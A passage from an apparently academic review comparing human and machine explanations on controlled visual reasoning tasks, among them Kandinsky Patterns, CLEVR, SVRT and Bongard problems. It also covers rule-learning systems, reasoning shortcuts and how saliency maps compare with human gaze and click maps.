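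The other two challenges are Nine Circles, whose figures show nine circles in a regular grid, and Blue and Yellow Circles, whose figures show circles of equal size in those two colours. Müller and Holzinger state the rule only for Objects and Shapes, so anyone who attempts the other two faces Problem 1. The researchers ask for a network that classifies the figures and an explanation in natural language.

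Each of these two challenges includes figures that belong to the pattern, figures that do not, and "almost true" figures, which satisfy a hypothesis similar to the ground truth but not the ground truth itself. For the two-pair pattern, two red circles with two blue squares would be almost true. A classifier that handles ordinary negative figures well but fails on the almost-true ones has probably learned a similar rule instead of the correct one.

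Holzinger and colleagues consider Blue and Yellow Circles the most difficult of the three. They compare it with Bongard-LOGO, another set of visual puzzles, because in both, people see a recognisable arrangement of small objects as a whole. A good explanation then describes the form the objects make together, which even an accurate list of the individual circles would leave out.

### What people mention when they explain the figures

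Holzinger, Kickmeier-Rust and Müller (2019) ran an online study of how people explain such images and reported preliminary results from 271 participants in *KANDINSKY Patterns as IQ-Test for Machine Learning*. Most explanations referred to the shape, colour or size of individual elements, or to the number of objects. People were significantly less likely to make comparisons, such as "more", "less", "bigger" or "smaller". The location of the objects played almost no role in their explanations.

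The finding about location is a little surprising, because the project began with pathologists who talk about geometric arrangement. Pathologists may mention arrangement because it matters for a diagnosis, while participants in an online study may have had less reason to. What people mention must depend partly on the rules behind the figures they see. If location rarely distinguishes one category from another, it is sensible to leave it out, and we can learn little from the omission about how people explain things in general.

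The preference for individual properties could matter for a pattern like the one with two pairs. Its ground truth is about relations, since it requires objects to match or differ but doesn't name any particular shape or colour. Someone who describes figures object by object might well settle on "two triangles and two circles", which is the mistake in *h*₂. The study does not test this, but a researcher could easily check it by showing such a person two squares and two circles and seeing whether she revises her rule.

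Holzinger and colleagues called a comparison with machine explanations the next step, but they do not seem to have published one. In 2021, they still planned a comparison with human performance, to measure how well people describe and distinguish the patterns. They did not assume that people would do better than machines.

*Toward human-level concept learning* (Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues, 2023) suggests comparing people and machines by showing them true and false figures alternately and following how they refine their hypotheses. With the two-pair pattern, a true figure containing two blue circles, a red triangle and a yellow triangle might suggest *h*₂. A true figure with squares would force the solver to give up the named shapes, perhaps in favour of *h*₁. A false figure with two red circles and two blue squares would then force the solver to think about colour. A person and a program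 could make quite different mistakes before reaching equivalent rules, and comparing only their final answers would not show those differences.

Without this comparison, the 271 people's answers indicate which kinds of reasons people tend to give, but not whether machines give the same ones.

### From classifiers to written rules

Müller and Holzinger accept a successful classifier, such as a trained neural network, as an explanation in itself, though they recognise that such a function is usually highly non-linear and high-dimensional. Researchers can run it on as many figures as they like to find where it fails, but they still need to solve Problem 2 to say what it has learned.

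Other systems produce the rule directly. Many of them belong to inductive logic programming, a branch of AI in which a program learns logical rules from examples. The program receives background facts, positive examples and negative examples. It looks for rules that, together with the facts, imply all of the positive examples and none of the negative ones. For the two-pair pattern, one could write the desired rule like this, with A, B, C and D standing for the four objects:

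*belongs* ← *same-shape*(A, B), *same-colour*(A, B), *same-shape*(C, D), *different-colour*(C, D)

The arrow means "if", and the commas mean "and". Writing the rule this way makes the errors in the two hypotheses easy to see. *h*₁ omits the two conditions about colour, and *h*₂ adds conditions that require A and B to be circles and C and D to be triangles. A person can read the rule, a computer can apply it to new figures, and either can identify which condition to change.

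But a readable rule can still be wrong. If the examples include none of the 72 figures that refute *h*₁, then *h*₁ is a valid solution to the learning problem. It is also shorter than the correct rule, so a program biased toward simple rules would select it.

*Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (2021) expresses the classification rules of several Kandinsky data sets, including one with nine circles, as logic programs. Some need only one clause, an "if" rule like the one above, and others need three or four. The paper also covers the CLEVR-Hans scenes that Stammer and colleagues built, for which the researchers supplied the logic program. When people supply the rule in this way, its correctness is not evidence of what a system can learn from the images.

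αILP, which Shindo and colleagues published in 2023, learns its logic programs from visual input. Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, describe it as combining a trained perception module with a converter that turns the module's output into symbolic facts. A fact of this kind might be that object 1 is red. The rule learner then works with facts instead of pixels.

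Gao and colleagues object that such systems depend on labels for the individual objects. They call this label leakage, since the system is given the symbols that the images contain. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to learn a category from raw images, because a system that starts with "red", "circle" and "triangle" already has the words people will use to judge its explanation.

Their own system, γILP, learns without these labels. For Kandinsky Patterns, a pre-trained network first converts the image of each object into an embedding. The system then groups similar embeddings into clusters, and each variable in a rule stands for the objects in one cluster. Since the system has no names for the relations between objects, it uses placeholders and learns which combinations of placeholders and variables help predict whether a figure belongs to the pattern.

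The part that learns the rules is a neural network whose weights people can translate into logic. Each layer applies the formula

*f*(**x**) = ReLU(**Mx** − *d*) / (1 − *d*)

Here **x** lists which conditions are true, **M** contains the weights, which add up to 1 in each row, *d* is a fixed number, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose that *d* is 0.5 and that a row gives two conditions a weight of 0.5 each. The result is (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1 if both are true and (0.5 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0 if only one is, so the row behaves like "and". The network combines the results of several rules with the formula 1 − (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂)…, which equals 1 if any rule is fully satisfied and so behaves like "or". After training, the program multiplies the layers' weight matrices together and extracts one rule from each row of the product, keeping the conditions whose weights exceed a threshold.

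This still leaves a rule with unnamed relations. To interpret a placeholder, Gao and colleagues retrieve the objects that its variables stand for, and a vision-language model describes the relation in words. They report strong performance on Kandinsky Patterns. However, the vision-language model might misdescribe a relation that the system has learned correctly. If the placeholder stands for "same shape" and the model writes "same colour", readers would get the wrong rule. Researchers could catch this by applying the worded rule to new figures and comparing the results with the system's answers.

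Vision-language models can attempt the whole task at once by looking at the figures and stating a rule. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) uses sets of six positive and six negative images, including photographs, and looks for a program that captures the rule behind them. For the two-pair pattern, twelve images would settle the answer for at most 12 of the 495 combinations, so any solver, human or machine, has to rely on prior expectations about which rules are likely. Two solvers with different expectations may therefore state different rules, even though both have understood all twelve images.

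*RuleForge* (2026) trains a vision-language model to go from images to rules and from rules to images. Given a sheet of positive and negative examples, the model learns to pick the right rule from several options, explain it in words, judge whether a proposed rule fits, and list facts about the scene. Given a description of a rule, it writes a program that constructs a scene. A separate program, the Rule Checker, tests the result.

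Asking a model to produce a scene is a good way to check whether it understands a rule. A model could repeat the sentence about two pairs word for word and still draw two red circles with two blue squares, which a checker would reject. RuleForge supplies the rule separately for this task, so a correct scene shows that the model can apply a rule it has been given. Showing that it can discover the rule from examples would require other evidence.

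### Correct answers with the wrong concepts

Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network that recognises objects with a logical rule that works out the answer. These systems can look easier to explain than they are. One can read the rule and see how the network has labelled each object, but if researchers train the system only on its final answers, nothing guarantees that the label "red" corresponds to the colour red.

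*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) illustrates this with a variant of Kandinsky Patterns that resembles an IQ test question. The system receives two images that share a pattern and has to choose a third that completes it. For example, if the objects in each image have different colours, it should pick an image whose objects also have different colours. The data set contains 4,000 examples for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

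A reasoning shortcut is a way of getting the right answers from concepts that do not have their intended meaning. Suppose a network labels red as blue, blue as yellow and yellow as red, and labels circles as squares, squares as triangles and triangles as circles. It will then describe two red circles and a yellow triangle as two blue squares and a red circle. Every color and shape is wrong, but the two matching objects still match and the third still differs from them, so a rule that mentions only sameness and difference will give the correct answer.

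Three colour names can be assigned to three colours in 3! = 6 ways, and three shape names to three shapes in another six. All 36 possible labellings give perfect accuracy, but only one is correct. *BEARS* points out that the concepts of colour and shape could also be swapped in its task, because the logic treats them symmetrically. Including the swap would double the number to 72.

The two-pair pattern has the same weakness. Its ground truth treats shape and colour differently, so swapping the two would cause errors, but it doesn't refer to any particular shape or colour. A system with the correct rule would therefore classify all 495 combinations correctly under any of the 36 labellings. *h*₂ would be more sensitive because it refers to triangles and circles. A network that confused these shapes would sometimes give a different answer under *h*₂, but any of the six ways of assigning the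 colour names would still produce the same answers.

A blue circle was enough to expose the classifier that sorted by colour. This system accepts exactly the figures it should, so its set of counterfactual figures is empty and no test of its answers can reveal the problem. Its general rule is also correct as worded. The error appears only when the system explains a particular figure and describes two red circles as two blue squares.

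Researchers can find such errors by checking the network's output for individual objects, which is straightforward in generated images because every object's properties are known. They can also train the network on a few labelled objects. Correct labels for a red triangle and a blue circle would leave only one of the 36 labellings, but they would not rule out every swap of colour and shape. A network could output "red" for any triangle and "triangle" for any red object, and "blue" for any circle and "circle" for any blue object, and still label both objects correctly. A labelled red circle would reveal the swap, since such a network would call it a blue triangle.

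The problem also applies to newer tests such as Kand-Logic, a task used in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026). Each scene consists of three smaller figures with three objects each. The three colours in a figure can be all the same, all different, or two the same and one different, and so can the three shapes. A scene is valid if all three figures are of the same type in colour, shape, or both. The training set has 3,000 scenes, but since the rule does not refer to red or circles, more scenes of this kind would not teach a network what those words mean.

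To learn rules, αILP needs labels for the objects. Gao and colleagues criticise this requirement, but the labels also tie αILP's symbols to their ordinary meanings. γILP needs no labels, but it relies on a language model to supply the words afterwards. People rarely have trouble connecting symbols to words, because they learned "red" and "circle" long before they saw a Kandinsky Figure. A vision-language model has also learned such words elsewhere, so it probably won't systematically swap all the colour names, but it can still misidentify an object in a particular image. *RuleForge* trains its model to report facts about a scene as well as rules, so when an explanation is wrong, researchers can see whether the model misidentified the objects or reasoned badly about objects it had identified correctly.

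## What other controlled visual tasks can both people and algorithms explain?

A Kandinsky Pattern has a known rule but no record of the steps a solver should take to apply it. Some other controlled tasks provide those steps, some include people's results on the same images, and some require the solver to state a rule as the answer. A test set's data and answer format limit which explanations researchers can compare.

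### CLEVR: a program for every question

CLEVR supplies the steps for questions about rendered scenes. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, paired 100,000 images with about a million questions. Each scene contains three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. A computer placed the objects, so there is an exact list of their properties and positions, and every question has a program that runs on this list. For "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" the program is:

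`query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, relate(behind, unique(filter_shape(cylinder, scene())))))))`

The program runs from the inside out. It takes all the objects in the scene, keeps the cylinders, checks that there is exactly one, finds everything behind it, keeps the cubes, checks that only one is left, and reports that cube's colour. If a system explains its answer step by step, researchers can mark each step separately and might find, for example, that it located the right cylinder but confused "behind" with "in front".

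A correct answer doesn't show that a system took these steps. Johnson and colleagues run the program on a scene with a small cube at the front, a cylinder behind it and a large cube at the back. The answer is brown, but both cubes are brown, so a system that ignored the cylinder and looked for any cube would also be right. They use "effective question" to mean the shortest program that still gives the right answer. Here it is "What color is the cube?", which needs four functions instead of seven. The systems they tested made more errors as the effective question got longer, while the length of the full question seemed to make no difference. One would expect this if the systems often skipped or failed steps that did not affect the answer. Changing the colour of the front cube would show whether a system had skipped the cylinder.

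Other shortcuts involve position. In one scene, the question asks about a purple cube in front of a yellow sphere, and the correct cube is the only purple one in the front half of the image. A system can find it without locating the sphere. When Johnson and colleagues left out such questions, their best system did significantly worse at reporting the properties of objects. Some shortcuts do not require the image. A system given only the text correctly answered 60% of the questions about whether an object exists, where guessing would give 50%. Johnson and colleagues suspect that questions with longer descriptions, such as "large red cube", more often had the answer "no".

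They also trained systems on scenes in which cubes and cylinders never shared a colour, then swapped the two sets of colours. The best system's accuracy in naming the colour of these objects fell from 85% to 51%. It had apparently learned to use shape as a clue to colour, the reverse of the classifier that used red as a clue to "round".

*DDRprog* (2018) reports that later systems quickly solved CLEVR, some trained with the programs and some without. If a system writes a program before it answers, researchers can compare that program with the designers' version, but they have only the answer from a system that goes straight from image and question to answer.

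CLEVR also has human results, but these too are answers rather than explanations. Johnson and colleagues gave 5,500 questions to online workers and took the majority answer from three workers for each question. The programs are the designers' analysis of the questions, and nobody has shown that people follow the same steps. A person who notices that both cubes are brown may well ignore the cylinder, so a system that also ignores it is not necessarily less humanlike.

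### SVRT: how quickly people find a rule

The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT) has detailed results from people but no programs of steps. Fleuret, Li and colleagues devised its 23 problems in *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test* (2011). Each problem has two categories of black-and-white drawings. A computer generated the shapes at random, so they are unfamiliar to everyone, and the category depends only on the relations between them. In problem 1, the two shapes are identical in one category and different in the other. In problem 4, a small shape is either inside a large one or outside it.

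Twenty people each attempted all 23 problems. They saw one drawing at a time, chose a category and learned whether they were right. Earlier drawings stayed on the screen in their correct groups. A person passed a problem by giving seven correct answers in a row and failed after 35 drawings without such a run. People passed in 397 of 460 attempts, and on average they saw about six drawings before their run of correct answers began.

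Fleuret and colleagues' main learning algorithm was boosting, which combines many simple tests on measurements such as the number of black pixels in a rectangle. With ten training examples from each category, it did no better than guessing. With 10,000 examples, its error rate was below 10% on 11 problems and below 25% on another five.

Some of its success came from shortcuts. In problem 8, a small shape lies inside a large one in the first category but not in the second. Black pixels are more spread out when the shapes are apart, and a single threshold on this spread sorts 91% of the drawings correctly. The test for people would not have detected this shortcut, because it required only seven correct answers in a row within 35 drawings. A solver that is right 91% of the time, with errors falling at random, has a better than 99% chance of passing. Guessing would pass about 11% of the time.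 Fleuret and colleagues note that people tend to describe the categories in phrases such as "the two shapes are in contact", but their results record only which category people chose. The results are therefore good evidence of how quickly people learn to sort the drawings, but weaker evidence of which rule they used.

People and boosting also had difficulty with different problems. In problem 16, three pairs of shapes stand on either side of a vertical axis, and the categories differ in whether the shapes in each pair are mirror images or plain copies. Nine of the 20 people failed. Boosting had an error rate below 4% after 100 examples, because its measurements included a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves and makes symmetry easy to detect.

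### Can a network learn "same"?

SVRT later became central to a dispute over whether networks can learn the relation in problem 1. In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018), Kim and colleagues reported that their nine small networks were consistently less accurate on problems about sameness than on problems about spatial relations. People do not seem to share this difficulty, since *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) found no clear difference between human results on the two groups of problems. The gap was not large for the algorithms of 2011 either. *Few-Shot Abstract Visual Reasoning With Spectral Features* (2019) gives their best results as 81% for sameness and 88% for spatial relations.

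Kim and colleagues concluded that abstract visual reasoning probably needs feedback mechanisms, such as attention and working memory, which the human visual system has and their networks lacked. A version of their model with attention did not have the same trouble. Funke and colleagues reply that a mechanism can help with a task without being necessary for it. Their successful retest with ResNet-50, which has no feedback, supports this. The retest used far fewer training images than the million Kim and colleagues used, so more data does not explain its success. ResNet-50 was also much deeper and had already been trained to classify photographs, and the retest does not show which of these differences mattered.

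*The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) describes how Puebla and Bowers tested whether such networks had learned "same" or something narrower. They trained networks on problem 1 and tested them on new kinds of shape. The networks usually succeeded when the new images looked like the old ones, but misclassified images of lines or arrows that showed the same relation. A person who says "the two shapes are the same" would apply that rule to arrows without further training. If a network cannot, that sentence explains its answers poorly, even if the network sorts every SVRT drawing correctly.

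*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) makes the opposite claim. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) took the small network designs that Kim and colleagues had used and trained them on ten kinds of shape, including arrows and irregular polygons. They succeeded with meta-learning, in which a network is trained on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Failure under ordinary training therefore seems to reflect the training more than the limits of what these networks can represent. Researchers still have to test each network on shapes it has not seen.

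### Bongard problems: the answer is a sentence

Solvers answer SVRT problems with a category, so researchers who want a reason have to ask for it separately. In a Bongard problem, the solver's answer is the rule that distinguishes six drawings on the left from six on the right. In problem 6, for instance, the left side shows triangles and the right side quadrilaterals. Mikhail Bongard presented the original 100 problems in a 1970 book.

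*Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt et al., 2024) tested eight vision-language models and 20 people on these puzzles. The best model, OpenAI's o1, solved 43 of the 100, and the best person solved 68 of the 99 that people attempted. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger et al., 2026) puts the average for people in that study at about 47, which is close to o1's score. But most people solved 31 problems that o1 missed, and o1 solved 16 that most people missed. The models did especially badly on spatial problems, and none of them solved problem 8, in which the shapes are on the right in one group and on the left in the other.

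A sentence is harder to mark than a category, because a correct rule can be worded in many ways and an unintended rule may also separate the 12 drawings. Wüst and colleagues used GPT-4o, one of the models they tested, to judge the models' answers. Langenfeld and colleagues had two people mark the answers and accepted a rule only if both agreed. Multiple choice avoids the problem but makes the task easier. When o1 chose from all 100 pairs of rules, it solved 57 problems, and with ten options it solved 91. With ten options, a solver can do well by ruling out the others, without being able to state the rule.

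### Failures to see and failures to reason

A solver may give a wrong rule because it misread the drawings, or because it saw them correctly and drew the wrong conclusion. Wüst and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes with two further tests. In one, they told the models what distinguished the two sides and asked which description fitted each drawing. In the other, they asked for several possible rules and checked whether the correct one was among them.

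o1 included the correct rule among its suggestions for 72 problems, far more than it solved, so coming up with the rule was often not the obstacle. The models did worse at sorting the drawings, and even the best in that test, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted all 12 correctly for only 30 problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o classified nearly every spiral as clockwise. In a problem about a circle's position relative to a notch in a larger shape, the models' answers tended to depend on whether the circle was on the left or right of the whole picture. This resembles the position shortcut in CLEVR.

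Wüst and colleagues conclude that perception is a key weakness. That seems right for the spirals, but the figure of 30 makes the weakness look worse than it is, because misclassifying even one of the 12 drawings counts as failing the problem. A model that sorted each drawing correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 12 right on only 28% of problems.

Of the 44 problems that o1 solved in at least two of three attempts, it passed all three tests on only 14. On nearly all the others, it stated the correct rule but did not sort all the drawings correctly. Wüst and colleagues suggest that models may infer a likely rule from the whole set of images without checking it against each one. They also acknowledge that the training data may have included the puzzles, in which case a model could have remembered some of the answers.

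Models might also find the drawings hard only because they learn mostly from photographs. To test this, Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk (2024), in *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models*, used photographs to illustrate the same kinds of concept in a set of 60 problems called Bongard-RWR. The best model solved 13, while 30 people averaged 39.2 and the least successful of them solved 23. Models did much better on photographs of everyday concepts, such as a person driving a car, where the best result was 57 out of 100. The abstract concepts therefore seem to cause much of the difficulty. Experts marked the human answers and a group of models marked the machine answers, so the comparison is not quite even, but this is unlikely to account for so wide a gap.

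People often solve these puzzles by comparing drawings from opposite sides, but the models did worse when Małkiński and colleagues asked them to do this. The models did better when they described each image separately and then looked for a rule in the descriptions, which raised the best score on Bongard-RWR from 5 to 13. A separate description can easily leave out the detail that matters, because it is written without seeing the other side.

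*Bongard-RWR+* (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) used image generators to expand the set to 5,400 problems. The best of four openly available models picked the correct concept 91% of the time from two options and 57% from 16, compared with 50% and about 6% for guessing. The model had therefore clearly recognised something, but often not enough to rule out every wrong concept.

Langenfeld and colleagues tied the stated rule more closely to the sorting. Their system has a model propose up to 12 rules and write programs that sort the drawings by each rule. It then adjusts numerical thresholds, such as how long and thin a shape must be to count as "elongated". If a program sorts at least 90% of the example drawings correctly, the system uses it to test the rule. Otherwise, the model sorts the drawings itself. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 44 problems to 51, above the average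 for people but below the 63 or so that the top five people averaged. Anyone can run the programs and see which drawings they accept. But each program is fitted to only a few drawings, so it may measure something other than what the stated rule describes.

They looked for signs of memorisation by swapping the two sides, and accuracy hardly changed. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because the models were given the correct rule in that test, so it could not show whether they had remembered the rule when solving the puzzles from scratch. All the models in these studies date from early 2025 or before, so the results do not establish limits on newer ones.

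*Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning* (2018) takes an older approach, building rules from a formal vocabulary of shapes and visual properties instead of writing sentences that must be graded. According to Wüst and colleagues, a later version showed reasonable agreement with Bongard's own solutions on a subset of 35 problems. The rules are exact, but they are limited to the vocabulary the designers chose.

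### Bongard-LOGO: rules without names

A hundred puzzles are too few to train a network from scratch. In 2020, Nie and colleagues published Bongard-LOGO, which has 12,000 problems and 627 concepts. The images come from programs in LOGO, a language that draws by moving a pen step by step. Researchers therefore have an exact record of the pen movements that made each shape, but there may be no ordinary word for the shape itself. A person might recognise a particular zigzag every time and still describe it badly, so a vague explanation would not show whether she had missed the rule or lacked the words for it.

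*RuleForge* points out that the standard test only requires solvers to classify images, not answer in words, even though programs generated the problems. Małkiński and colleagues warn that success at this kind of task may rest on superficial similarity. Pawlonka and colleagues' results give this warning some support, since a simple program that compared images by overall similarity performed strongly on their generated images. For shapes without names, researchers could ask people and systems to draw another example, which would not depend on vocabulary.

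### What the test sets supply

Most human results on these tasks are answers rather than explanations. Among the tasks described so far, explanations in people's own words come mainly from the studies of Kandinsky Patterns and Bongard problems. The table adds a few other test sets. Its entries for CLEVRER, CURI and Raven-style puzzles draw on the survey by Holzinger and colleagues, and a dash means the survey mentions no human results.

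| Test set | What the solver sees | Ground truth | Explanation that researchers can check | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandinsky Patterns | Figures inside and outside a pattern | A statement about the objects | Sentence or logical rule | Explanations |
| CLEVR | A rendered scene and a question | A list of objects and a program | Sequence of steps | Answers |
| CLEVRER | A video of colliding objects and a question | The objects' motions and collisions | Causes, and what would have happened otherwise | – |
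| CURI | A few positive and negative examples | A concept in a formal grammar | Logical rule | – |
| SVRT | Drawings from two categories | A relation between shapes | Sentence | Categories chosen and speed of learning |
| Raven-style puzzles | A 3 × 3 grid and candidate images | A relation within each row | Sentence or logical rule | Answers |
| Bongard problems | Six drawings against six | The designer's rule | Sentence or program | Stated rules |
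| Bongard-RWR | Six photographs against six | A concept of the kind in Bongard's puzzles | Sentence | Stated rules |
| Bongard-LOGO | Two sets of drawings and test images | A concept and the drawing programs | Sentence, where words exist, or a new drawing | Categories chosen |
| ARC | Pairs of coloured grids and a new grid | A transformation of the grid | Sentence or program | Solutions |

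## Do AI saliency maps mark the regions people attend to?

Researchers have compared saliency maps with human attention maps, mostly on photographs, and found partial agreement. The amount of agreement depends on the saliency method, what people were doing when their attention was recorded, and the formula used to measure the maps' similarity.

### Making the AI's map

Grad-CAM works from inside the network. The last convolutional layer of a classifier such as ResNet-50 outputs a stack of small grids called channels. Each channel responds to some learned feature, and each cell shows how strongly that feature occurs in one part of the image. Grad-CAM takes the score for a category, say "horse", and calculates its gradient, which is how much the score would change if the value in a cell rose slightly. The average gradient over a channel becomes that channel's weight, and the map is the weighted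 sum of the channels with negative values set to zero:

*S* = ReLU(Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ᵏ), where *w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢⱼ

Here *A*ᵏ is channel *k*, *y* is the category's score and *Z* is the number of cells. Suppose there are four cells and two channels. The first channel has the values (4, 0, 0, 2) and a weight of 0.5, and the second has (0, 2, 0, 4) and a weight of −0.5. The weighted sum is (2, −1, 0, −1), and setting the negative values to zero gives the map (2, 0, 0, 0). The fourth cell ends up at zero because it contains more evidence against "horse" than for it. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which is why Grad-CAM's maps look blurry.

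RISE needs no access to the inside of the network. It hides random parts of the image, feeds the network many such copies, and records the probability of "horse" for each. A pixel's importance is the total probability over the copies in which it was visible. For example, suppose an image has four cells, and the network gives a probability of 0.9 whenever the top left cell is visible and 0.1 otherwise. There are six ways to show two of the four cells, and each cell is visible in three of them. The top left cell gets 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7, and each of the others gets 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1. The other cells don't affect the probability, but each still gets 0.9 from the copy it shares with the top left cell.

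Random masks may also show some pixels more often than others, which inflates those pixels' totals. Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) therefore tested both the original RISE and a corrected version in *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*.

### Making the human map

An eye tracker records fixations, the short pauses of the gaze between jumps. To make a heat map, Qi and colleagues put a 1 at every fixation on an empty grid the size of the image, then blurred each point over about half a degree of the visual field. Fixations are direct evidence of where people looked, but people also look at things that turn out not to matter and can notice things without looking straight at them.

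Clicks record what people think is important. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) collected them with an online game called ClickMe. The player saw a photograph with its category and painted over the most informative parts with the mouse, while a network tried to recognise the object from the painted parts alone. The player got more points the faster the network succeeded, and the round ended after seven seconds. The network was included to make the game fun and discourage random painting. In total, 1,235 players made 472,946 maps of 196,499 images. For animals, they nearly always painted the face, even on snakes.

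To check that these regions mattered, the researchers flashed partly hidden photographs to 120 people, who had about half a second to say whether each one contained an animal. Those who saw the regions from ClickMe reached their best performance once 40% of the important area, or just 6% of the image, was visible. Another group saw regions from Salicon, a dataset based on mouse movements during free viewing, and did not reach their best until the whole image was visible. So the clicked regions are enough for recognition, and they are not simply the most eye-catching ones. Similarly, *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) found that maps from *Clicktionary*, an earlier two-player version of the game, were at best weakly related to saliency maps from either people or models.

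The easiest human map to obtain is a box or outline drawn around the object. Many datasets already include these, but they record only where the object is, not which parts of it people used.

### Three ways to score the same two maps

For example, a figure might contain a red circle, a blue circle, a red square and a yellow triangle. A person says the figure belongs to a category because two objects have the same shape, and marks the two circles. An AI gives the same answer because two objects have the same colour, and its saliency map marks the red circle and the red square. With one cell per object, in the order listed, the human map is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and the AI's map is (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0).

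Cosine similarity treats each map as a list of numbers and measures the angle between them:

cos(*θ*) = (*X* · *Y*) / (‖*X*‖ ‖*Y*‖)

Multiplying the maps cell by cell and adding the results gives a numerator of 0.25. Each map has a length of √0.5, so the denominator is 0.5 and the similarity is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Identical maps score 1, and maps with no overlap score 0.

KL divergence treats the maps as probability distributions and measures how badly one predicts the other, so lower is better. Qi and colleagues use the form

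KL(*P*, *Q*) = Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ log(*ε* + *Q*ᵢ / (*ε* + *P*ᵢ))

where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If *Q* is the human map and *P* the AI's, nearly all of the divergence comes from the blue circle, which the person marked and the AI gave no weight. The result is about 4.3 if *ε* is 0.0001 and 7.7 if it is 0.0000001. A single missed object can therefore dominate the score, though blurred maps have few exact zeros.

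Intersection over union works on marked cells and ignores how strongly they are marked. If *G* is the set of cells the person marked and *S* the set the AI marked, then

IoU = |*G* ∩ *S*| / |*G* ∪ *S*|

The maps share one cell and cover three between them, so the overlap is 1/3.

All three formulas can give broad maps good scores even when they are uninformative, which matters for the results below. Suppose the AI's map gave every object the same weight, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Its cosine similarity to the human map would be 0.71, its KL divergence 0.69 and its overlap 1/2, all better than the original map's scores, even though it wouldn't distinguish between the objects. A correlation avoids this problem by subtracting each map's average first. It gives the original map a score of 0, which seems fair, since two objects picked at random would on average include one of the person's two.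 The correlation is undefined for the flat map because its weights don't vary.

### The noise ceiling

People do not agree perfectly with one another, so a model cannot be expected to agree perfectly with them. Researchers therefore divide a model's score by a noise ceiling, which measures how much people agree with one another and can be calculated in more than one way.

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) split the ClickMe players into two random halves 1,000 times and correlated the halves' average maps each time. The mean correlation was 0.66. Their best ordinary network reached 38% of that, a raw correlation of about 0.25.

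In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) compared one person's gaze with another's and found an average correlation of 0.272 on one task and 0.248 on the other. Their best model's raw correlation with human gaze was 0.243 on the first task, which they report as 89% of the human upper bound.

The raw correlations are almost the same, but one is 38% of its ceiling and the other is 89%. The studies used different images, tasks and kinds of map, so the match may not mean much, but it shows that the percentages can't be interpreted without their ceilings. A model could also exceed the correlation between two individuals, which the 89% figure treats as the maximum. If each person's map were a shared pattern plus independent noise, a model that reproduced the shared pattern exactly would correlate with each person at about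 √0.272, or 0.52, nearly twice that supposed maximum. The 89% therefore means that the model predicts a person's gaze almost as well as one other person's gaze does.

Averaging several people's maps reduces noise. *GLIMPSE* (2025) tests saliency maps for a vision-language model with 32 billion parameters. It uses only questions for which at least three people had made a map, and compares the model's map with the average of the human maps.

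### People look differently when they explain

A noise ceiling cannot correct for giving people the wrong task, and it is not obvious which task is right. Saliency maps could be compared with people who are classifying, because the maps show what contributed to a classification, or with people who are explaining, because the maps are meant to explain. Qi and colleagues made both comparisons.

Sixty-two people, mostly students in their early twenties, viewed 160 photographs from 20 categories, such as ants, lemons, harps and umbrellas. In the first task, they named the object aloud as soon as they recognised it. In the second, they saw the same photographs with the correct names and typed an explanation of why each name applied, as if to a young child who had never seen the object. An eye tracker recorded their gaze during both tasks.

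A clustering program then grouped the participants by where they looked and in what order. In both tasks it found an explorative group, whose gaze ranged widely over the image, and a focused group, whose gaze stayed on a smaller part of the object. In the naming task, the focused group was faster (945 milliseconds versus 1,015, adjusted for English proficiency) and about as accurate.

Two computer vision experts rated how well each group's explanations would teach a beginner, and gave the explorative group 4.4 out of 7 and the focused group 3.7. But other people who had to guess the object from the explanation alone were right 63% of the time with the focused group's explanations and 53% with the explorative group's. The explorative group used more visual descriptions, such as "black and white stripes", whereas the focused group relied more on related concepts, such as calling a sofa a kind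 of chair.

People did not keep to one viewing style across tasks. They looked around much more when explaining than when naming (*t*(60) = 11.95, *p* < .001, *d* = 1.53), and how explorative someone was in the first task did not significantly predict how explorative they were in the second (*r* = .16, *p* = .21).

Qi and colleagues used Grad-CAM, RISE and the corrected RISE to make saliency maps of ResNet-50's answers. They compared these with four human maps of each photograph, one for each group in each task. The table gives the results of an analysis of variance. *F* compares the variation a factor produces with the variation left unexplained, and partial *η*² is the factor's share of the variation once the other factors are set aside. Every effect listed has *p* < .001.

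| Effect on similarity | *F* (cosine) | Partial *η*² (cosine) | *F* (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: naming or explaining | 240.46 | .60 | 133.81 |
| Strategy: explorative or focused | 296.74 | .65 | 350.14 |
| Saliency method | 265.87 | .63 | 176.61 |
| Task × strategy | 243.68 | .61 | 124.38 |
| Task × strategy × method | 76.44 | .32 | 11.79 |

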